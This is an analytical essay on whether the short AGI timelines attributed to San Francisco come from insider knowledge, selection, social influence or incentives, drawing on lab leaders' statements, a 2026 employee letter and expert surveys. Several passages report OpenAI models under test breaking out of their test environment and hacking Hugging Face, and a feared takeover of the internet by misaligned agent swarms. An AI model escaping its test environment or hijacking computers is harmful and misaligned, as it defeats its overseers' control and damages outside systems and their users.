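# Short AI Timelines in San Francisco: Insider Knowledge or Echo Chamber?

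## What the claim about San Francisco says

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in San Francisco and the towns to its south. People at those companies, and the investors, researchers and friends around them, have a reputation for expecting human-level AI within a few years, much sooner than most people elsewhere do. Admirers think this group sees the evidence first, while critics think its members are isolated from other views and repeat one another.

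The milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. A person's timeline is their forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, usually given as the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. A short timeline puts that year within about five years of the forecast. Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Fortune (2025), defined it as intelligence far beyond the human level in "virtually all domains of interest".

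### Aschenbrenner's few hundred people

The best-known version of the admiring view is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI smarter than its makers. "You can see the future first in San Francisco," Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote. By his rough estimate, only a few hundred people, mainly in that city and at the AI labs, understood what was coming. He expected AGI by 2027 (which he called "strikingly plausible"), superintelligence by the end of the decade, and a race with China that would draw the US government into an AGI project of its own.

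The forecast rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI models keep gaining general abilities as their makers enlarge them and train them on more data with more computing power. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measured this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing power, had contributed about as much again. Together, the two increase what he called effective compute about tenfold a year.

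Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw computing grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and the models went, by Aschenbrenner's comparison, from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold over the next four years, producing another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. (Four years at the trend rate would give only 10,000-fold. The larger figure requires either spending or algorithms to grow at a rate near the top of his ranges.) He then added "unhobbling", which meant giving a model tools, letting it reason step by step, and turning it from a chatbot into an agent that works on its own. The result would be a model that can do the job of an AI researcher. With hundreds of millions of copies running, a decade of algorithmic progress might fit into a year or less. In his argument, this recursive self-improvement,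 in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, leads from AGI in 2027 to superintelligence a few years later.

Outsiders can estimate and check the growth in computing. The step from computing to "smart high-schooler" is an analogy and is much less exact. Aschenbrenner himself called such comparisons difficult and flawed.

The argument is also odd support for a claim about San Francisco, because so little of it required being there. The computing figures came from public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that he had drawn on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". In his account, people had once derided the few hundred as crazy, but they had turned out right because they "trusted the trendlines". People anywhere could have drawn the same lines, so his account credits the few hundred with believing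 public evidence rather than with having private evidence.

The argument does rely on insiders on one question, which is whether labs could keep making progress as they ran out of internet text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public crawl of the web contained perhaps 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point, so progress would stall regardless of earlier trends unless someone found a way around the shortage. Aschenbrenner reported that industry insiders were "very bullish", quoted a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that data would not block progress, and noted that the labs were not publishing the relevant research. He also gave a general argument that models could learn more from less text. An outsider in June 2024 could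 not check the insiders' optimism, but working at a lab might give someone useful knowledge about this kind of question.

The closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, appeals more directly to the believers' credentials. Aschenbrenner wrote that readers may think the "SF-folk" are crazy, but that these are the people who invented and built the technology. Their view was not representative of their industry at the time. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, from the news site Axios, described his view of AGI as a minority one. It reported that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought AGI would grow out of language models, but that experts more broadly thought it would not.

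### Schmidt's consensus

Less than a year later, in April 2025, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, told a summit that AGI would arrive within three to five years and that superintelligence would follow within six, "just based on scaling". He called this the San Francisco consensus because everyone who believed it was in San Francisco. "It may be in the water," he added, according to the transcript *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*. Al-Sibai, in *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*, took the label as a joke about beliefs held only in that city.

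Schmidt's joke is partly a criticism, and he made the same criticism seriously in a talk in Paris that July. He said the people he works with in San Francisco "have all basically convinced themselves", as Sadki (2025) reports in *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. He added that their agreement did not make them right.

Schmidt gave a fuller statement in December 2025 in *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes its three tenets. Schmidt wrote that most of those leading AI development believe in scaling laws, the idea that ever-larger models can continue to drive rapid progress. They think the timeline is much shorter than people used to expect, and many now foresee superintelligence within two to five years. They are also betting that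 transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, will bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

A person can accept the other two tenets without accepting the one about benefits, which is not about timing. For example, someone can expect superintelligence in three years and dread it. Schmidt noted that AI experts are split between "doomers" and "accelerationists". If anything sets San Francisco apart, it is the belief in scaling and the dates that people derive from it.

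Schmidt hedged the essay in several ways. He compared the consensus he described to the Keynesian one after the Second World War and to the free-market Washington consensus, each of which mixed observable truths with ideological commitments. He recalled that many in Silicon Valley had been too optimistic about what the internet would do to society. He also wrote that some leading thinkers doubt that language models lead to AGI at all, that many Europeans are more skeptical about the pace, and that China has focused less on AGI and more on practical uses.

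The predicted date has also moved earlier. Six years from April 2025 is spring 2031, but in a March 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt said people in San Francisco expected superintelligence in two to three years, which means early 2029 at the latest. He also described his friends' scenario, in which a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent and runs as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million. The copies need no housing or salary, and progress accelerates sharply. Schmidt said this was not happening yet. His own estimates have tended to be about twice as long as his friends'. In December 2025, he told a Harvard audience that when people in San Francisco said recursive self-improvement was two years away, he doubled it to four, The Sociable reported.

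This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Schmidt is one man describing his acquaintances. In the March interview he said "Everyone in San Francisco believes this", then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway". Most of the city's more than 800,000 residents do not work on AI. Second, people define AGI differently, so two people who both say "AGI in four years" may be forecasting quite different machines. Schmidt means AI as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist and politician. Aschenbrenner's test was whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique of Aschenbrenner, takes AGI to be AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

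The belief has persisted. In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 477* that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control or understanding (Clark, 2026).

### The place and the profession

The claim uses "San Francisco" as shorthand, since not all major AI developers are in the city. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there, and Google and Meta are within an hour's drive to the south. But Google DeepMind, which trains Google's leading models, is based in London. OpenAI also has offices in London, and protesters have marched from them to Google DeepMind's, according to a photo caption in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026). DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is in Hangzhou.

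Wladawsky-Berger quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying in 2025 that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans was "probably three to five years away". That is a short timeline, or close to one, from someone who runs a lab in London, more than 5,000 miles from the Bay Area. So at least some of the belief in short timelines attributed to San Francisco comes from working in AI rather than from living there. But Hassabis is only one chief executive, and he has ties to California through the company he works for, which is based there.

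### Two kinds of bubble

Critics who call San Francisco a bubble may mean a closed circle of opinion, whose members hear mostly from one another, or a financial bubble, in which investors pay more for AI companies and data centers than future profits will justify. Schmidt meant the financial kind in Paris when he described executives who expected the industry to overbuild and expected their rivals to lose the money. He called that a "classic bubble", though he thought software would find a use for the hardware. By October 2026 he was denying that AI was a financial bubble and pointing to Anthropic's revenue growth, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026).

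Neither kind implies the other. Many investors lost their savings in the dot-com crash of 2000 even though they were right that the internet would spread everywhere. AGI could arrive on schedule and still ruin shareholders if competition drives its price down to the cost of electricity. AI companies could also profit for decades from systems that never amount to AGI.

### Three questions and four explanations

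The claim about San Francisco combines three questions. The first is whether people there have shorter timelines than comparable people elsewhere. The groups need to be comparable because comparing a San Francisco engineer with the general public mixes up the effect of the city with the effect of knowing about AI. The second is whether people there have forecast better, which takes dated predictions and someone to score them. The third is why they hold their beliefs.

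A belief can spread from person to person and still be correct, as when a whole town picks it up from one well-informed neighbor. People with inside knowledge can also be wrong, for example if a lab's staff have real secrets but read too much into them.

Four explanations for the belief come up again and again, and all of them may be partly true.

The first possibility is that insiders have short timelines because they know things outsiders don't. Lab staff can use models before release, see which experiments worked and hear how much computing their employer has ordered. If this information explains their timelines, access to it should matter more than where someone lives. A researcher who trains models should have a shorter timeline than a lawyer at the same lab, and a researcher at Google DeepMind in London should have a similar timeline to one at OpenAI. Insiders should also forecast better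 than equally careful outsiders, especially over the next year or so, since few secrets stay useful for longer. When the labs publish, outsiders should move toward the insiders' view. If insiders move toward the outsiders' view instead, their information was of little use.

Selection could produce short timelines in San Francisco without anyone learning anything or changing their mind. A graduate who expects AGI by 2030 has a strong reason to move there and join a lab, while one who expects it in 2080 has a reason to do something else. An employee who stops believing in short timelines has a reason to leave. Aschenbrenner's history of the few hundred people who believed while others scoffed fits selection at least as well as it fits private knowledge. If selection is the cause, employees' timelines should already be short on their first day, change little with years of service, and be shorter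 than those of people who turned the job down. Publishing what the labs know would not close the gap, because secrets would not have caused it. Selection also doesn't settle whether the belief is accurate, since the people who joined early may simply have read the evidence best.

Another possible cause is social influence, with newcomers picking up the views of their colleagues, housemates and friends. If this is the main cause, timelines should shorten after people arrive, and by more than the news warrants. Friends' timelines should change together, even if the friends have access to different information. People should cite the same few essays and podcasts as their reasons, and those who move away should drift back toward the views of their new neighbors. Gossip, which Aschenbrenner listed among his own sources, makes social influence hard to distinguish from inside information. When a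 newcomer's forecast drops from 2045 to 2030 in six months, the cause may be peer pressure or a true rumor about an experiment that worked. Outsiders can't tell which until the experiment becomes public.

Incentives could also explain the forecasts. Short timelines help a lab raise money, recruit staff and get governments' attention, and they give employees a reason to think their shares will make them rich. If people shorten their forecasts because they benefit from doing so, their public forecasts should be shorter than their anonymous ones. Executives raising money should be more bullish than academics with nothing to sell, and people should not save and bet as their forecasts imply. Sincere wishful thinking is harder to detect, because someone who has talked himself into a belief will bet on it too. Aschenbrenner is an example. Axios warned readers in June 2024 that he was an AI investor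 and so not a disinterested party, and Situational Awareness, the San Francisco investment firm he founded that September, operates on the view that AI will dominate global market returns over the next decade. But by his own account he had already made a leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, before he had a fund or a famous essay to promote. The fund cannot have produced his belief, though it may well make it harder for him to give up.

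## What lab leaders and staff say in public

Schmidt was describing other people's beliefs. Many of those people also state their own views in public, and they agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. The table lists seven people who run AI companies or hold senior jobs at them.

| Speaker | Works in | Date | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | San Francisco | December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity"; no year | No measurable threshold |
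| Greg Brockman, president, OpenAI | San Francisco | September 2026 | Already here, in his personal view | AGI, which he left users to define |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | San Francisco | January 2026 | Perhaps one to two years, perhaps much longer | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas | January 2026 | By the end of 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than any one human |
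| Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | London | October 2026 | Two to three years | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |
| Shane Legg, co-founder, Google DeepMind | London | December 2025 | Even odds by 2028 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks a typical person can |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, vice president, Google | Seattle | September 2026 | Already here, since the first large language models | Generality, at any level of skill |

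Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Brockman gave his view to reporters at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Amodei's estimate comes from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and Musk gave his at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Musk had earlier predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks as a miss. Legg, on DeepMind's podcast, repeated a forecast he has held for more than a decade.

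Only three of the seven work in San Francisco, and Hassabis and Legg, who both have short timelines, are in London. That counts against explanations that depend on the city itself, such as its shared houses and parties. Social influence could still play a part, because the leaders of a small industry know one another and read one another's essays wherever they live.

The two Londoners are also unusually clear, since each gives both a date and a definition. San Francisco's leaders increasingly describe something already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He gave no date for AGI. His most checkable claim came from a recent incident in which OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environment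 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Hassabis's AGI forecast has held fairly steady in calendar years and become narrower, although it seems to have shortened quickly. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. By October he was saying two to three and telling the *Wall Street Journal* that he kept moving the date nearer, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper (2026). But he was already saying "three to five years" in 2025, which meant 2028 to 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029. Repeating "three to five years" in June 2026 had moved the dates later, and his October forecast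 returned them to about where they had been.

### What counts as AGI

Two of the seven, Agüera y Arcas and Brockman, think AGI has already arrived, but they mean different things by it. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). He thinks many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. Brockman was talking about a 2026 model that does complex professional work.

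OpenAI has defined AGI in several ways. Its charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the company has also described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans, as the Substack writer enlightenedspectator points out. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second. OpenAI also has a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization, and none of the levels is labeled AGI. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025.

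Sam Altman has made conflicting statements about whether AGI has arrived. In an interview covered by Windows Central, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by". He told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He also said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. His statements about the singularity have varied too. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) appeared in July, and in December he described it as imminent.

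OpenAI released Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but did not officially call the model AGI, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted. Brockman said the same day that AI had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently a system adapts to new problems. The AI researcher Toby Walsh replied that the test covers only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Another expert told the Australian Computer Society that nobody could judge whether Astra qualified without a stable definition of AGI.

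Hassabis has proposed a much more demanding test, which he calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026) reports the proposal and Hassabis's forecast in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Someone who says AGI is already here may therefore expect slower progress than Hassabis, who says it is two or three years off, so ranking people by the year they name could put them in the wrong order.

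The term "recursive self-improvement" is also becoming ambiguous. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined it as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". By September, Amodei was using the term for AI doing a growing share of that work, and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who missed the change in definition would think that Anthropic's AI had begun building its own successors autonomously over the summer.

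### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw a real risk that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

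The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. That evening Andrew Trask compared slightly higher counts with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the results:

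| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google figure is the least reliable. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so that number must be for DeepMind or something close to it, while the signatures include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's true share is probably lower. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, and since both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, the city doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI risk, and its chief executive signed.

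A person could sign the statement without having short timelines, so the list of 1,200 signers does not show how many of them do. The statement gives no date and does not mention AGI. It attributes the belief about automation to the companies, and says only that they "could be" close. A signer who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of runaway progress by 2030 could still want the government to prepare for it. Mowshowitz reads more into the list, writing that it shows "unmistakably" that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon. Some of them surely do. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that many experts consider one plausible within two years.

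The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects the signers' comments under a heading about how little they agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, mainly wanted to build awareness that companies need to coordinate, and would rather the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily first.

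OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the statement, so some people may have signed because they had just learned how badly a model could behave, without changing their view of when AGI would arrive. Signing was also fairly safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some signers were not researchers, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta, who may know little more about unreleased models than someone who follows the news closely.

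The missing names are also hard to interpret. About 96% of the employees in Trask's count did not sign, but some may not have heard about the statement in time, and Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people. The senior signatures are the most informative part of the list. Chief scientists know how much research their own companies have automated, and several of them told the government that full automation might be close, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the idea was silly.

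### Insiders who expect a longer wait

Some of the best-known people in the field have given longer timelines. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the AI agents of the time lacked too many abilities, including learning continually from experience. A month later, on the same podcast, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a human does. Sutskever, who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, argued that the age of scaling was giving way to a period when progress would again depend on new research ideas. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, who left to start his own company, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world works, for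 example from video.

These views all predate Astra and the acceleration that Amodei described in 2026, so they are better evidence of how insiders differed in late 2025 than of what these three expect now. They do show that people can work at the center of the industry without accepting Schmidt's version of the consensus. Karpathy and Sutskever became well known at a San Francisco lab, and they expressed their doubts on a podcast that people at the labs follow closely.

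They also disagree with the others less than it seems. A decade from October 2025 is 2035, and Sutskever's range starts in 2030, which would count as a short timeline. LeCun objects more to the method than to the goal. Both 2029 and 2035 are soon for anyone deciding whether to start a long degree or build a power plant.

Other skeptics object to the label. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness said that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human mind and learn better from far less reading. Neither objection includes a date, so someone could agree with both men and still expect AI to do most office work by 2028.

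### What the speakers gain and what they give up

Public statements are a poor sample of what insiders believe, because a chief executive who says the singularity is near is more likely to make headlines than an engineer who expects AGI in 2045. Seven or even seventy people chosen for being quotable cannot represent the tens of thousands who work at these companies.

Lab leaders and staff also gain money and recruits when people believe timelines are short, which is a reason to discount what they say, but not to ignore it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about AI progress over the previous 18 months.

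The same leaders are also asking governments to restrain them, which they would be unlikely to do if their public statements were only marketing. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, binding Anthropic as well as everyone else. Altman called the same day for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it," since Altman heads one of the biggest AI labs.

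Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. Anthropic went further and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described this plan as a way to slow self-improvement.

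These measures are small next to the danger Amodei describes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that critical capabilities might be six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Waiting periods of 14 days each would then add 84 days. Amodei himself proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days per model, as Parekh points out in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

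A call for restraint can also be good for business, because it presents the product as powerful and the company as responsible, and a rule that binds everyone may hurt smaller rivals most. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The six-week delay is better evidence that Amodei means what he says, because Anthropic delayed alone while its competitors were free to keep training.

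## Surveys of AI company staff, researchers, forecasters and the public

Surveys can reach employees whom journalists never quote. Researchers ask every respondent the same question and usually promise anonymity, which reduces the incentive to sound bullish. But none of the surveys below gives separate results for more than a handful of people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The questions also differ too much for the answers in the last column to be compared directly.

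| Date | Who answered | Question | Median or main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 published AI researchers | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2061 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| Autumn 2023 | The same survey | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 2116 |
| Published March 2025 | 475 AI researchers, mostly academics | Will scaling up current methods produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
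| August to September 2025 | 25 researchers at labs, universities and elsewhere | Is there a clear path to automating AI research? | Most lab staff said yes; academics were divided |
| 2025 | Over 300 people at a San Francisco AI conference | How much will OpenAI's revenue grow in a year? | $10 billion |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 52 AI industry and policy professionals | How likely is "rapid" AI progress by 2030? | 15% |
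| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | When is there a 50% chance that AI can do over 90% of job roles? | 2033 |
| April to May 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Undated | Staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley | When could AI do 95% of fully remote jobs? | Before the end of 2030, for more than half |

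### Sampling the companies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues made the most direct attempt to sample company staff for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They listed the companies that had trained the largest models, those whose models ranked highest on a public leaderboard, and the AI startups that had raised the most money. They then picked research and engineering staff at random within each company. For comparison, they recruited economists, AI policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate).

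Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents gave the probability that experts would judge each description the best match for reality. These were the average answers:

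| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy professionals (52) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely, and AI professionals gave it only two percentage points more than economists did. The public gave it the highest probability. This may not mean the public is the most bullish group, because people with no firm view tend to spread their probabilities evenly, which raises the figure for the least likely option.

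The second row combines 27 people from industry with 25 from policy institutes, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differed. The industry staff gave the rapid scenario an average probability of at most 31%, and almost certainly less, since 31% assumes that all 25 policy researchers gave it no chance. On average, these 27 people did not share the expectations that Schmidt attributes to San Francisco.

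Their economic forecasts look ordinary too. The AI professionals' median forecast for annual US growth to 2030 was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. The two groups differed more about 2050, and most when they assumed rapid AI progress, with the AI professionals expecting growth of 5.3% a year and the economists 3.5%. Karger and colleagues concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. Industry staff also mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did when explaining their productivity forecasts.

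How widely the results apply depends on who answered. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to industry staff, and 30 people finished the survey, a response rate of under 2%. Three did not meet the criteria, leaving 27. About four in five invitations went to employees of well-funded startups, many of which use AI models but don't train the leading ones, so the 27 may include few people who have worked on a frontier model.

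The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, well below what a senior researcher at a frontier lab earns. Someone who expects AGI in two years may not want to spend a working day on it, but people who think about AGI constantly may be more likely to enjoy it. The resulting bias in who responds could be large in either direction. If half of all staff had short timelines but were half as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up only a third of the respondents. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers to match the people they had invited but did not do this for the smaller groups, and they caution that those results describe only the people they recruited.

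Even if the 27 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the median for the whole industry could plausibly lie anywhere between the 9th and 19th of their answers, ranked from lowest to highest.

The estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed and when. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts answered a shortened version of the same survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. The median for AI industry and policy professionals was 23%, compared with 15%. Most of the new panel answered after several more months of AI progress, and it is unclear from the data whether this mattered more than the change in participants.

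### The standing panel

That separate panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has answered monthly questions since the summer of 2025. Karger helps run it, so the two projects are not fully independent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

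Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between types of expert. They compared each pair of groups on every question with a clear "faster" and "slower" direction. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The industry group should have stood out if working in the AI industry gave people much shorter timelines or attracted people who already had them.

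This finding is weaker evidence about the frontier labs themselves. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. If all 20 expected AGI by 2028 and the other 56 expected it around 2045, the group's median would still be around 2045, much like everyone else's. The finding is evidence against general optimism across the AI business, but the survey could have missed a strong belief confined to a few labs.

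The panel did disagree sharply with the heads of those labs. Murphy and colleagues write that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel rejected. Amodei had suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the panel's median forecast was for white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030. But the panel was more bullish than the public. It expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public expected 10%.

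Together with the 27 industry respondents in the other survey, the panel suggests that the typical person in the AI industry is more cautious than the people who run the biggest labs. This doesn't establish a gap between chief executives and their own employees, because staff of the five companies made up only 6% of the panel. Neither survey has enough OpenAI engineers, for example, to tell whether they are more cautious than Altman. Part of the gap may also come from comparing quotable leaders with the panel's median, which doesn't reflect the views of its boldest members.

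### A disputed question

The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panelists, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first published this widely repeated result incorrectly, as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030.

Two experts can both expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario while disagreeing about how likely it is to win the vote. One might feel sure that 2030 will look moderate and give "rapid" no chance of winning, but expect the evidence to be mixed enough for 23% of the panel to choose it. The other might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panelist chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect no one to. The published figure doesn't show which view the experts hold. After readers pointed this out, the researchers corrected the report to say that the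 average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. The "slow" scenario, which had the least progress of the options, included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can resolve most customer complaints. People who expected AI to stall had to choose it along with people who expected steady improvement, while some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Respondents could choose whichever description fitted best, so the options did not exclude anyone's view, but the label "slow" may have made a fairly ambitious forecast seem cautious.

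The later survey by Karger and colleagues avoided the first problem by having people give probabilities. It kept the three scenarios.

### When the panel expects AGI

In the panel's eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, members forecast AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much to run as a human doing the same work, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

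The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

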